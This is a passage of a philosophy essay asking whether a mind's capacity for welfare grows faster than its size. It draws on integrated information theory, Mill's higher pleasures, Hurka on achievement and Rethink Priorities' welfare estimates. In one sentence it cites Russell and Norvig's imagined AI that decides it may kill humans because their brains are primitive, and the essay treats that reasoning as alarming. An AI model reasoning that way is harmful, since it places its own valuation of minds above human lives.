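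But it is doubtful that extra relations make a pain worse. Suppose a woman with a toothache gains a new sense. Her brain now has many more distinctions, some of which overlap with those involved in the pain. The structure that includes her toothache is larger, but she need not mind the toothache any more than before. Some relations might make suffering worse, such as those that connect pain with fear or with a sense of being trapped. A count that weights these the same as relations between pain and background colours measures how complex her experience is rather than how badly she feels.

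### Aaronson's conscious grid

In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the theory attributes consciousness to very simple machines. He considered networks of identical logic gates that only encode data so that a receiver can correct errors. Some of these networks are expander graphs, in which each unit has few connections but any division of the network into two large parts cuts many connections, so integration keeps rising as the network grows. By the measure Aaronson used, a sufficiently large network would be far more conscious than a human, though it would do nothing anyone would regard as intelligent.

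Tononi accepted the conclusion and argued, in a reply subtitled *the conscious grid*, that even a flat grid of simple gates could be conscious. He asked Aaronson to think about staring at a blank wall. The experience is simple in one sense, but the wall appears as an expanse of countless places, each positioned relative to all the others. Much of the back of the human cortex has a grid-like arrangement, and Tononi took this to be the physical basis for the experience of space. He also thought that intuitions about which machines are conscious were poor evidence against a theory that explains why the cortex supports consciousness and the cerebellum doesn't.

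If we disregard our intuitions about simple grids, as is reasonable for unfamiliar machines, the theory has to be supported by evidence about brains. That evidence tells us little about how much consciousness a large grid would have, because a theory that explains the cerebellum might still be wrong about everything that isn't a brain.

Tononi's reply supports the argument about welfare even less. If welfare capacity were proportional to Φ, a modest grid of logic gates could matter more than all of humanity, even if it experienced only an empty expanse. Tononi's blank wall example makes it easier to believe that a grid has experiences, but also suggests that those experiences would be neither very good nor very bad. Someone who accepts his reply therefore has good reason to reject a simple link between Φ and welfare.

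The exchange also shows that whether the theory would favour small minds or vast ones depends on the version used, even though both versions treat consciousness as integrated information. Aaronson worked with an earlier, simpler measure based on a single cut. In a square grid of n gates, a straight cut through the middle severs only about √n connections, so a measure limited by that cut would grow with an exponent of about 0.5, which would favour small minds. The fourth version adds up all the relations, which produces the doubly exponential limits and would favour vast minds.

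### What the experiments can test

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain because there are too many ways to divide and combine its units. Full calculations are feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. Researchers instead test the theory's predictions about when people are conscious and which parts of the brain are responsible.

In one method, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the brain's response is. Tononi and Boly report that complexity is high when people are awake or dreaming, including during vivid dreams under the anaesthetic ketamine, and low in dreamless sleep or dreamless anaesthesia. They describe the complexity score as a crude proxy for the brain's capacity for integrated information. These results support a connection between consciousness and integration, but other theories could also predict that a conscious brain responds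 in complex ways.

The most prominent test compared IIT with global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and other researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, ran the experiments. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scans, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside it.

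IIT predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the image was shown and that areas there would stay synchronised. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found activity at the back that tracked how long the image lasted, but not the sustained synchrony. They found some information about the images at the front, but less than workspace theory predicted, and generally no second burst when the image vanished. Each theory passed some tests and failed others. The missing synchrony is a particular problem for IIT because the theory depends heavily on connections. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that their predictions about the back of the cortex remain controversial.

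Even a complete success would not have tested the growth of Φ, because the experiment concerned where consciousness arises in brains of roughly the same size. IIT uses φ to answer that question and the sum of distinctions and relations to measure the amount of consciousness, so it could be right about the location and wrong about the amount. To test growth with size, researchers would need independent evidence of how conscious different systems are, and people's reports have no scale that could distinguish a doubling from an increase of 10^72.

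Some critics doubt that experiments could ever settle whether integrated information theory is true. A network with feedback loops can have high Φ, but a network without them can be built to give the same outputs and has a Φ of zero. Scientists who rely on what a system says or does can't tell which of the two is conscious. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many current theories, including those based on causal structure, fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) answers that healthy adults can check reports against their own experience, which gives researchers a starting point that the network without feedback loops doesn't provide. This may justify testing the theory in humans, but it is much weaker support for applying the theory's numbers to minds unlike ours.

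### What rival theories imply about size

On global workspace theory, a larger mind with more competing processes need not have more experience if its workspace admits only one item at a time. A designer could enlarge the workspace, but the theory gives no reason to expect the amount of experience to grow faster than the workspace. Broadcasting might also require the same amount of machinery in a mind of any size, which would give larger minds only a limited advantage.

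Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. A larger mind could monitor more of its own states, and so might have more conscious states at once. If each state needed its own monitor, the number of conscious states would rise roughly in proportion to the compute they required. If one monitor could cover many states, larger minds would have somewhat more conscious states per unit of compute until the monitor reached its limit. These implications follow from the basic idea, but the theories' supporters have not tested them.

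Global workspace and higher-order theories allow for consciousness in ordinary computers more readily than IIT does. Scientific American notes that IIT and global workspace theory reach opposite conclusions about engineered machines. *AI and Consciousness* describes a 2017 article in which leading supporters of workspace and higher-order theories argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. On these theories, a program running on standard chips could be a mind, and more compute could enlarge it, but neither theory predicts anything like the growth in IIT's limits. An argument from IIT for one vast digital mind therefore can't rely on the rival theories' greater openness to consciousness in ordinary computers.

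## The argument from reflection and higher goods

A large mind can do things that a small one can't, such as think about its own feelings, understand the world, carry out long plans and have friends. If these abilities give it access to goods far better than anything a simple mind can enjoy, larger minds might have more welfare capacity per unit of size as well as more in total.

The simplest version of this argument is Robert Wiblin's Mouse+, a mouse with extra brain machinery. Tomasik calls it a dominance argument, a term from game theory, where one strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. But Mouse+ dominates only a single mouse, not the whole group of mice that the same compute could run.

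We could imagine a Mouse++ that dominates Mouse+, and so on up to a mind of any size. Suppose each mind is twice as large as the last but has only 1 per cent more welfare capacity. Every step would satisfy the dominance argument, but the largest mind would be a terrible use of compute.

### What complex minds can have

A hedonist can argue that complex minds have richer pleasures. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and that people who know both kinds should judge between them. If they wouldn't give up one pleasure for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of, the first is higher in quality. Beaumont's *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* sets out the usual reading of Mill, on which a pleasure's value depends on its quality as well as its intensity and duration.

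This gives hedonists a promising way to argue for superlinear growth, because quality can multiply quantity. Suppose the amount of pleasure a mind can feel rises in proportion to its compute, as it might on Trammell's summing rule, and the quality of its best pleasures rises by 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. Capacity then grows as compute to the power of about 1.04, and a mind with a million times as much compute has about 1.8 times as much capacity per unit of compute. A steeper rise in quality would give large minds a bigger advantage. But if quality stops rising once a mind is clever enough to enjoy poetry, for example, further increases in compute bring no further advantage per unit.

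Desire theorists can point out that complex minds can want things that simple ones can't, such as to finish a novel. But it isn't obvious that complex minds have more desires, since a bee might want to visit each of a thousand flowers. It also isn't obvious that satisfying more desires makes a life better. Derek Parfit imagined an addict who keeps wanting a drug and always gets it. The addict satisfies many desires without having a better life than other people.

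Some desire theorists therefore count only desires that the person endorses, for example by wanting to have them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet this requirement. A mind presumably has to represent its own desires to endorse them, which gives complex minds an advantage over very simple ones. But among minds that can do this, one with twice as many desires has only twice as many to endorse. A mind could also endorse its endorsements, but it is hard to believe that this would make its life much better.

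On objective list theories, complex minds can have goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, which may be out of reach for many animals. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have more and deeper friendships than humans, for far longer, though a single giant mind would have no one to befriend. Knowledge and achievement are the easiest of these goods to test for superlinear growth, because Hurka (2024) set out a way to measure both.

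### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp devised a well-known test of whether some goods outweigh any amount of others. BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces it from his *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). In the story, you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. As the composer Joseph Haydn, you will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. As an oyster, you will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

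If each year adds the same small amount of pleasure, a long enough oyster life contains more pleasure than Haydn's. Someone who would still choose Haydn's life may think that its goods are *lexically superior* to the oyster's, meaning that some amount of the higher good is more valuable than any amount of the lower one. The name comes from dictionary order, in which later letters matter only when the first letters are the same.

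Crisp's choice is between two possible lives for one subject, whereas the choice about compute is between different numbers of subjects. Mill's test has the same limit, because it considers only as much of the lower pleasure as one person is capable of experiencing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, point out that superiority could hold within lives without holding between populations. Someone could prefer Haydn's life to an oyster's life of any length and still think a trillion contented oysters better than one Haydn.

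On the total view, enough oysters would outweigh Haydn if his welfare is finite and each oyster has some fixed amount of positive welfare. Higher goods can then only multiply a mind's capacity for welfare by a finite factor, and the larger mind is the better use of compute only if that factor is greater than the ratio of the two minds' sizes.

The story also includes no mind larger than Haydn's. Even if one Haydn were better than any number of oysters, a mind a million times the size of his might not be better than a million Haydns, because it might only have more of the same kinds of goods.

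### A series of small steps

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define two forms of superiority. One good is *strongly* superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is *weakly* superior if enough of it is better than any amount of the other. They consider a series of goods, each slightly worse than the one before. For example, we could start with Haydn's life, make it a little less rich at each step, and end with the oyster's.

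They proved that if the first good in such a series is even weakly superior to the last, some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one. Suppose ten Haydn lives are better than any number of oyster lives, and consider a life in between. If ten Haydn lives are also better than any number of these intermediate lives, Haydn's life is weakly superior to the intermediate one. If not, some number of intermediate lives, say fifty, is at least as good as ten Haydn lives. Those fifty are then better than any number of oyster lives, so the intermediate life is weakly superior to the oyster's. Either way, weak superiority holds between two lives that are closer together in the series, and we can repeat the argument until the two are neighbours. The proof assumes that we can rank any two collections of lives and that the rankings are consistent.

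This result is awkward for anyone who thinks that large minds are lexically superior to small ones. At some point on the scale, enough minds of one size would be better than any number of very slightly smaller minds. Someone with enough resources should then make every mind just large enough to be above that point. Making minds larger still would help only if there were another such point higher up, or if welfare capacity above that point grew more than proportionally with size.

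Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see two ways to respond. One is to reject superiority because a series of small losses can't add up to a radical one. The other is to accept superiority but deny that it requires a radical difference in value. In their example, single units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before. The total value of the third good can never exceed 4 (2 + 1 + ½ and so on), so one unit of the first good is better than any amount of the third, even though it is worth only two and a half times as much as one unit of the third.

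The second response doesn't help defend vast minds on the total view. It makes the higher good superior by assuming that each extra unit of the lower good adds less value than the one before, but on the total view the millionth small mind adds as much value as the first.

### Thresholds and open-ended goods

Higher goods might require only a minimum level of complexity, so that a mind has to be about as complex as a human's to love music but doesn't love it more as it grows further. Or they might be open-ended, so that a larger mind can always have more of them. In the table, a mind needs 100 units of compute to have higher goods, a mind of exactly that size has a welfare capacity of 1,000, and the compute budget is 1,000,000 units.

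| Growth of capacity above the threshold | 10,000 minds of size 100 | 100 minds of size 10,000 | One mind of size 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| With the square root of size | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| In proportion to size | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| With size to the power 1.2 | 10 million | about 25 million | about 63 million |

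If capacity above the threshold grows more slowly than size, or not at all, the best mind is one that only just reaches the threshold. The giant mind is best only if its goods keep growing faster than its size. Comparing humans with simpler animals can't show which row is right, because all four rows could be the same for every mind up to size 100.

Hurka rejects sharp thresholds for the value of knowledge and achievement. Some people think that trivial knowledge, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach, has no value. Hurka objects that if value begins only at a certain level of significance, many items just below that level are worth less together than a single item just above it. If he is right, a mind slightly too simple for the best goods may still have goods nearly as valuable. This would make the jump in value at the threshold smaller but wouldn't give larger minds any new advantage.

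There is some evidence that the range of things a mind can do grows slowly with its size. Tomasik cites counts of 59 distinct behaviours for honeybees, 22 for North American moose and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. A dolphin has thousands of times as many neurons as a bee but only about twice as many behaviours. The counts are crude, and one dolphin behaviour may involve far more thought than one bee behaviour, but they don't suggest that the number of abilities grows faster than the number of neurons.

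### Plans within plans

Hurka and Tasioulas disagree in *Games and the Good* about why playing games is valuable. Hurka argues in his half that difficult achievements are good in themselves and that much of their difficulty comes from how their goals fit together. In his simple model, each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. If the seven instead consist of one main goal that depends on two others, each of which depends on two more, the lowest four are worth one unit each, the two above them three each and the main goal seven, for a total of 17.

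The claim that Shulman and Bostrom's digital "super-achievers", who pursue ever more elaborate projects, are valuable relies on this account. How fast that value grows depends on the pattern of goals. The table extends Hurka's model to a plan with 1,023 goals.

| Pattern of goals | 7 goals | 1,023 goals | Units per goal in the larger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 7 | 1,023 | 1 |
| One main goal, with all the others as direct means | 13 | 2,045 | about 2 |
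| Two direct means to each goal above the lowest level | 17 | 9,217 | about 9 |
| A single chain, each goal a means to the next | 28 | 523,776 | 512 |

When each goal branches into two, doubling the number of goals raises the average value per goal by about one unit. Total value therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of goals, with an exponent of about 1.1 between a thousand goals and a million. For the chain, the exponent is close to 2. This scoring makes a thousand tasks in a row worth more than 50 times as much as an intricate plan with the same number of parts, which is hard to believe. Hurka attaches no significance to the exact numbers and calls this the most simple-minded way to assign them. His claim that structure adds value is compatible with many rates of growth.

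Hurka also thinks that variety matters. An assembly-line worker may make many movements to earn a day's pay, but the movements add little value because they are all alike. We could allow for this by counting the *kinds* of goal that serve as means instead of the goals themselves. If there were only 50 kinds, no goal could be worth more than 51 units, so the value of very large plans could not keep growing faster than the number of goals.

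Large plans may also need more compute per goal. Hurka notes that they require more self-monitoring and control. In the branching pattern, the average goal is worth about 3.7 times as much in the plan with 1,023 goals as in the plan with seven. If the average goal also took 3.7 times as much compute to manage, the larger plan would have no advantage per unit of compute.

Large plans can also fail in more ways. If each of the 1,023 goals has a 99 per cent chance of success and the main goal requires all of them, the whole plan will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. This reduces the welfare a planner can expect, but not the planner's capacity for welfare, which depends on the best possible outcome.

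Small minds can also work together. Hurka thinks people's achievements gain value when they intentionally contribute to a group's larger goal. A thousand small minds working on one plan could each have this good. Tasioulas, in the other half of the paper, argues that the primary good in games is play, not achievement. If so, small minds may lose little, since play presumably demands much less of a mind than a plan with a thousand parts.

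### Knowing more and understanding more

Hurka measures knowledge the way he measures achievement, with explanations in place of plans. Someone who knows seven unconnected facts has seven units of value, while someone who uses a general law to explain two principles, and each principle to explain two facts, has 17. Bringing knowledge together in one mind is an advantage because if seven people each knew one of the seven truths, none of them would understand how one truth explained another.

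Other parts of Hurka's account limit how far this can go. Learning more truths of the same kind has little or no value, so the variety of a mind's knowledge matters most. Knowing truths that apply to more of the universe is better, but Hurka thinks the added value diminishes as scope increases and has an upper limit. Otherwise, knowing one scientific law would be vastly more valuable than knowing a particular fact. Hurka's example of a great advance is Newton's single explanation of falling bodies on Earth and the orbits of the planets, which unified subjects that had seemed separate. A vast mind could make more discoveries like this only as long as separate subjects remained to be unified.

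Small minds can also repeat the same knowledge. If a thousand minds each understand Newton's laws, that good exists a thousand times. A giant mind has it once, and storing a thousand copies of the laws wouldn't improve its life. The giant is therefore the better use of compute only if it understands things that the small minds can't, and if this extra understanding is worth more than having the small minds' best understanding repeated in each of them.

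### Reflection on one's own feelings

Thinking about one's own feelings can make both good and bad states more extreme. Peter Singer argues that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse would, because humans anticipate more, remember in more detail and know more about what is happening to them. Dread can begin months before any pain, and an illness can make someone's plans seem meaningless. Reflection can also add to happiness, as when a woman enjoys her work and is glad that her life includes it.

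But reflection can increase capacity greatly without making it grow faster than size. Suppose each layer of reflection adds half as much suffering as the layer below it. A pain of 10 units then brings 5 units of distress about the pain, 2.5 units of distress about that distress, and so on. Even with endless layers, the total can't exceed 20 units. A small mind that can reflect gets nearly all of this increase with a few layers, so the gain per unit of size is greatest in minds just complex enough to reflect. For larger minds to have more capacity per unit of size, reflection would have to keep getting more powerful as they grew.

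Reflection can also reduce suffering. A patient may know that an operation will help and that the pain will soon end, while a dog at the vet knows neither. Some of the most intense pleasures may need little reflection. Tomasik cites the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who links consciousness to the size of groups of neurons that are active together. She notes that these groups are smaller during pleasures in which people lose their sense of self, though these pleasures are among the most emotionally intense.

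A simpler mind may also have less enjoyment to offset its pain. Tomasik imagines Harry, who is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee starts to hurt. Once the pain falls to 50 nerve signals, against 500 signals of enjoyment, he decides that it doesn't really hurt any more. Sam, a snail, also receives 50 pain signals, from an electric shock, but has only five signals of enjoyment and recoils at once. The same number of pain signals is trivial to Harry but may be among the worst things that ever happen to Sam.

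Carl Shulman replied that Harry could still make choices if all his feelings became ten times weaker, but would remember his earlier feelings as more intense. This suggests that the absolute strength of feelings matters as well as their relative strength. Tomasik answered that if Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, Sam too would report that they had been stronger before. Memory can therefore show that feelings have weakened within one mind, but not whether Harry's feelings are stronger than Sam's.

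Consolation does little to reduce welfare capacity, because capacity depends on the worst state a mind can be in, and consolation can fail. For example, a patient who wrongly believes that the pain will never end feels dread and isn't comforted. Sam's case is a more serious challenge. If the badness of pain depends on how much of a mind it fills, a snail's worst state could be as bad as a human's, and reflection would add nothing to capacity.

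### Are we biased towards minds like ours?

Only humans have ranked these goods. Mill wanted judges who knew both kinds of pleasure, but no human has experienced an oyster's pleasure, and Crisp has to describe it by comparing it with a drunk human's. Tomasik suspects that giving more weight to complex brains is partly a matter of taste, and suggests that ethics should be about what matters to other organisms, not what we find beautiful. This weighting is also convenient, since life would be much harder if we had to give mice and insects equal weight.

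Shulman and Bostrom were suspicious of the idea that human-sized minds are the most efficient. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, raises a similar worry about the idea that typically human mental traits are the most valuable. It adds that the traits' seeming so may be less of a coincidence if humans in some sense construct moral values than if moral facts don't depend on us.

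Hurka's account is partly open to this charge, because one reason he gives for valuing wide-ranging knowledge is that it exercises impressive and distinctively human rational powers. But he also argues that knowledge is a match between a mind and the world, and that the match is more extensive when the knowledge covers more of the world. This reason doesn't depend on human traits and could apply to any mind, including one that knew far more than humans do.

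A preference for human traits also wouldn't explain why anyone would favour minds far larger than ours. If the best goods are open-ended, humans rank below such minds. In a textbook passage that Tomasik quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig imagine an AI that learns from our treatment of insects and decides it may kill humans because our brains are primitive compared with its own. People who find that reasoning alarming have a motive to reject the argument for vast minds.

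Even if Haydn's life is preferable to an oyster's, it is a large further step to conclude that a vast mind would be better than a million Haydns. By Mill's test, a competent judge would need to know both a human's goods and the vast mind's. Mill dismissed the opinion of a satisfied pig because it knows only its own side of the question, and humans likewise know only their own side when they judge the goods of a vast mind.

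## The case for proportional, slower or no growth with size

A snail may have a worst possible moment that is as bad for it as ours would be for us, even though it can't dread an operation or plan a symphony. Someone who believes this can deny that welfare capacity grows with size at all. Others think that it grows, but only in proportion to size or more slowly. None of these views favours a few vast minds over many small ones, and some imply that a fixed budget does the most good when spent on the smallest minds that can feel anything.

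### Size neutrality

Size neutrality is the view that W(n) is the same for every mind that has any welfare. Tomasik argues for it from the mind's own point of view. More neural tissue may respond when a man stubs his toe than when an electric shock kills a fruit fly. But the man soon forgets his toe, while the shock may be the most overwhelming event in the fly's life. Perhaps, then, the strength of a signal is relative to the mind that receives it. The fly is one agent that prefers some outcomes to others, however few neurons it has, and what matters to it is how close it is to its own worst outcome.

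The apparent unity of experience supports this view. Suppose different parts of a brain produce feelings of 3, 1, −4 and 2, and the person is aware only of the total, 2. A brain with a thousand such parts could produce totals on the same scale as those of a brain with four. Tomasik allows that this unity may be an illusion, in which case the separate parts might matter.

In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver attributes an evolutionary argument to Visak. According to this argument, how good or bad an experience feels reflects how much an animal's situation helps or threatens its evolutionary fitness, compared with its other options. A beetle in a bird's beak faces as complete a threat as a human in a tiger's jaws. If both animals' feelings represent the threat in much the same way, the beetle's experience is as bad as the human's.

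But someone who thinks experiences differ in size will deny that the two animals' feelings represent the threat in the same way. Two fuel gauges can both point to "empty" even if one tank holds a hundred times as much as the other. Similarly, a beetle and a human could both be at the bottom of their ranges even if one range is wider than the other.

The argument from relative signal strength can also lead to implausible conclusions. Tomasik reports Daniel Dewey's suggestion that an experience might be more intense if it takes up a larger share of the states a mind can be in. A system with only two states, pain and no pain, would then suffer immensely. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of size neutrality must set a minimum standard for what counts as a mind. Tomasik is undecided between the two sides and thinks that neither weighting all minds equally nor weighting them purely by size is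 right.

### Extra tissue with other jobs

The case for sublinear growth is easier to accept, because it allows a human to have a greater capacity than a fly. Much of what a large brain adds may have little to do with feeling. Chittka and Niven, whom Tomasik quotes, argue that attention, a sense of number and the ability to categorise things may need very few neurons. Large animals need larger neurons for physical reasons, and their brains repeat the same circuits many times. This repetition makes perception more precise and increases storage, but Chittka and Niven doubt that it often produces new kinds of behaviour.

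Controlling the body also takes up brain tissue. According to another passage that Tomasik quotes, *Stegosaurus* survived with a tiny brain, and a substantial part of an elephant's much larger brain serves bodily functions such as digestion. Suppose one brain has 1,000 units of tissue, 200 of them involved in feeling, and another has 100,000 units, 2,000 of them involved in feeling. If capacity is proportional to the tissue involved in feeling, the second brain is a hundred times larger but has only ten times the capacity, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

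This is a good reason to expect sublinear growth across animals, but it applies less clearly to digital minds. A digital mind may have no gut to run or skin to monitor, and a designer could use extra compute for whatever produces feeling. The elephant's extra tissue would then reflect a difference in design rather than an effect of size. Noise is more likely to be a problem for both animals and digital minds. Tomasik suggests that larger circuits may be noisier and so need more redundancy, in which case some of the extra compute would be needed to keep the mind reliable.

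In another argument, Tomasik treats a human brain as a million parts, each with as many neurons as an insect. If a tenth of these parts are in distress at any moment, and a punch in the face raises the number from 100,000 to 200,000, the punch adds 100,000 insects' worth of suffering. The added suffering then scales with brain size to the power of 5/6. Over a lifetime, however, the brain has on average a million times the suffering of an insect that spends a tenth of its life in distress, so the exponent is 1.

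Tomasik warns that the numbers in the punch example are contrived. Welfare capacity depends on how many parts of a brain could be in distress at once, not on how many a particular punch affects. If a fifth of the parts could be in distress at once in a brain of any size, capacity would be proportional to size. Capacity grows more slowly than size only if that share falls as brains get larger. Tomasik guesses from intuition that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, despite having about 100,000 times as many neurons. If moral weight scales as a power of neuron count, that implies an exponent of at most 0.4.

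### Neurons as a rough multiplier

If each part of a mind contributes about the same amount, and the parts neither strengthen nor duplicate one another's contributions, welfare capacity is proportional to size. Tomasik mentions one comparison that fits this. Humans have roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as rodents, and their "hedonic hotspots", small brain regions that amplify pleasure, are also about 1,000 times as large (about a cubic centimetre, compared with a cubic millimetre). In this case, the tissue involved in feeling seems to have grown in proportion to the rest of the brain, though this doesn't show that human pleasure is 1,000 times as great.

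People usually adopt proportional weights for practical reasons. Shriver describes proposals by several writers, including the philosophers Mark Budolfson and William MacAskill and the economist Dean Spears, to use neuron counts as a rough guide when comparing species. These writers don't claim that welfare depends directly on the number of neurons. Economists similarly use income to compare large groups of people, though they know it measures welfare imperfectly. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a human would get about 390 times the weight of a chicken. Improving ten humans' lives by a fifth of their welfare range would then do as much good as improving 3,900 chickens' lives by a fifth of theirs.

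Economic analyses often give animals no weight, and Shriver thinks that using neuron counts would be better. But a square-root rule would also be better than no weight, so this doesn't support an exponent of 1 in particular. Under a square-root rule, a human would count for about 20 chickens, compared with 390 under an exponent of 1.

### Do more neurons mean more feeling?

Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments that more neurons mean more welfare, and argues against the idea that each neuron matters by itself. A neuron that relays a pain signal could do the same job in a circuit for pleasure, or in one that produces no feeling. Shriver concludes that we have no more reason to count a neuron considered alone as bad than as good, so adding one shouldn't change the welfare we expect a system to have. This counts against the view that each neuron suffers a little, but not against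 the claim that more neurons widen the range of possible welfare in both directions.

To test that claim, Shriver imagines a small network in which a chain of five extra neurons replaces a direct connection. Each neuron always triggers the next, so the network responds to every input as it did before. It now has 62.5 per cent more neurons, but it seems implausible that it has 62.5 per cent more capacity. The example shows that *wasted* neurons add nothing. A supporter of neuron counts can reply that evolution tends to remove wasted neurons, so extra neurons in real brains usually do something.

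Extra neurons may make experience richer. Shriver discusses two possibilities from an unpublished draft by Henry Shevlin. Suppose a simple mind can distinguish ten levels between its worst and best feelings, and a more complex one can distinguish a hundred. On the "compression" account, the complex mind has the same range with finer gradations, like a ruler marked in millimetres instead of centimetres. On the "expansion" account, the new levels extend the range at both ends. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer expansion. Even if expansion is correct, how fast the range grows depends on how many levels each extra neuron adds.

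A more general argument suggests that the intensity of pain levels off as brains grow. Any response to pain has a maximum, such as the fastest an animal can pull its foot away. Once enough neurons fire to produce that response, additional neurons make no observable difference to it. There is therefore no evident evolutionary reason for pain to become more intense with every increase in brain size. Shriver explains that extra neurons instead help an animal weigh its pain against other needs and respond more flexibly.

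Experiments haven't found a simple link between neurons and feeling either. In some studies, painful stimulation over eight days increased the volume of several brain regions, and people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to heat and cold. But in people with chronic pain, researchers have more often found that regions associated with pain are smaller. The relationship between pain and brain activity is also complicated. In 2013 Wager and colleagues trained a computer program to tell from brain scans whether someone was in acute pain, with over 90 per cent accuracy. The program relied on decreased activity in some places as well as increased activity in others. And two people who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 can have very different brain activity.

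These findings count against measuring pain by the number of active neurons. They are weaker evidence about how welfare capacity grows with brain size, because they all concern humans, whose brains differ far less in size from one another than from a bee's.

Intelligence is another possible link between brain size and welfare capacity, but a weak one. Humans are more intelligent than elephants, which have three times as many neurons, and shrews, which have larger brains relative to their bodies. How much information a brain can process also depends on its connections, the speed of its signals and its energy supply. Small brains can use more energy, and so do more computation, per gram. If Fischer had to choose a single proxy, he would lean towards the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. But this would rank capuchin monkeys above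 gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Even a good measure of intelligence might not track welfare, since few people think that a clever adult's pain matters more than a child's.

Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one input among many. If certain kinds of learning or attention are what matter, we can test animals for them directly. Rethink Priorities notes that bees recognise objects across different senses and even play.

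Giving neuron counts a modest weight is difficult because the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose we think it equally likely that a human has 390 times a chicken's capacity, in proportion to neuron count, or only three times. If we measure in human units, a chicken's expected capacity is about a sixth of a human's. If we measure in chicken units, a human's expected capacity is about 196 times a chicken's. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the neuron count barely affects the first result and almost entirely determines the second.

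### Welfare ranges from lists of capacities

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, part of a project that ran from May 2021 to October 2022, compares animals' welfare ranges, or welfare capacities. It sets the top of the human range at the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well below the greatest pleasure a human could feel.

Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pleasure directly, so Rethink Priorities' project began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. The researchers listed traits that might indicate how well an animal's feelings perform these functions, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each. *The Welfare Range Table* covers over 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The researchers then combined the results using several models and ran simulations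 to show how uncertain the estimates were.

| Species | Middle estimate (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
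| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

These figures appear to grow extremely slowly with neuron count. A chicken has about 1/390 of a human's neurons but about a third of a human's welfare range, which implies that welfare range grows as neuron count raised to the power of about 0.19. The same comparison for bees gives an exponent of about 0.23. On these figures, 390 chickens have about as many neurons as one human but a combined welfare range about 130 times as large. About 105,000 bees also have as many neurons as one human, and their combined range is about 7,500 times as large.

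The published figures are already reduced to account for the chance that an animal feels nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical account of the simulations, gives mean probabilities of sentience of 0.876 for chickens and 0.466 for bees. Dividing the figures by these probabilities gives rough welfare ranges of 0.38 for chickens and 0.15 for bees, if they are sentient, and lowers both exponents to about 0.16. The figures also include a partial adjustment for how fast each animal's experience seems to run.

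The estimates assume hedonism. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. Even with that reduction, the exponent for chickens would be only about 0.37.

But these exponents are weaker evidence for sublinear growth than they appear. The researchers mostly recorded each trait as present or absent, so a hen and a human could both get full credit for parental care. They also rarely found evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Rethink Priorities lowered an animal's estimate when evidence was missing, which has the opposite effect. It also admits that bees are implausibly ranked above salmon in welfare range.

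The starting assumptions also affect the estimates. Fischer, who wrote up the estimates, thinks that if hedonism is true, differences between species are probably small, and that anyone who proposes a large difference has to justify it. A method that begins this way will tend to find slow growth unless there is strong evidence against it. Fischer calls the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He has less confidence in the exact figures than in the general pattern, which puts other vertebrates within a factor of ten of humans, and invertebrates within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates.

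The project can't easily settle the question for digital minds. Fischer thinks that if hedonism is true, comparing the welfare ranges of AI systems and animals is basically intractable for now, because we have no reason to think any state of an AI system is the same type of state as an animal's pleasure or pain.

### When small minds dominate

The main drawback of slower growth is that very small minds may together matter more than everything else. When asked in 2015 whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses, MacAskill chose the horses because his best guess was that an animal's moral importance rises with the logarithm of its neural mass. He soon realised that this rule fitted his intuitions about insects badly.

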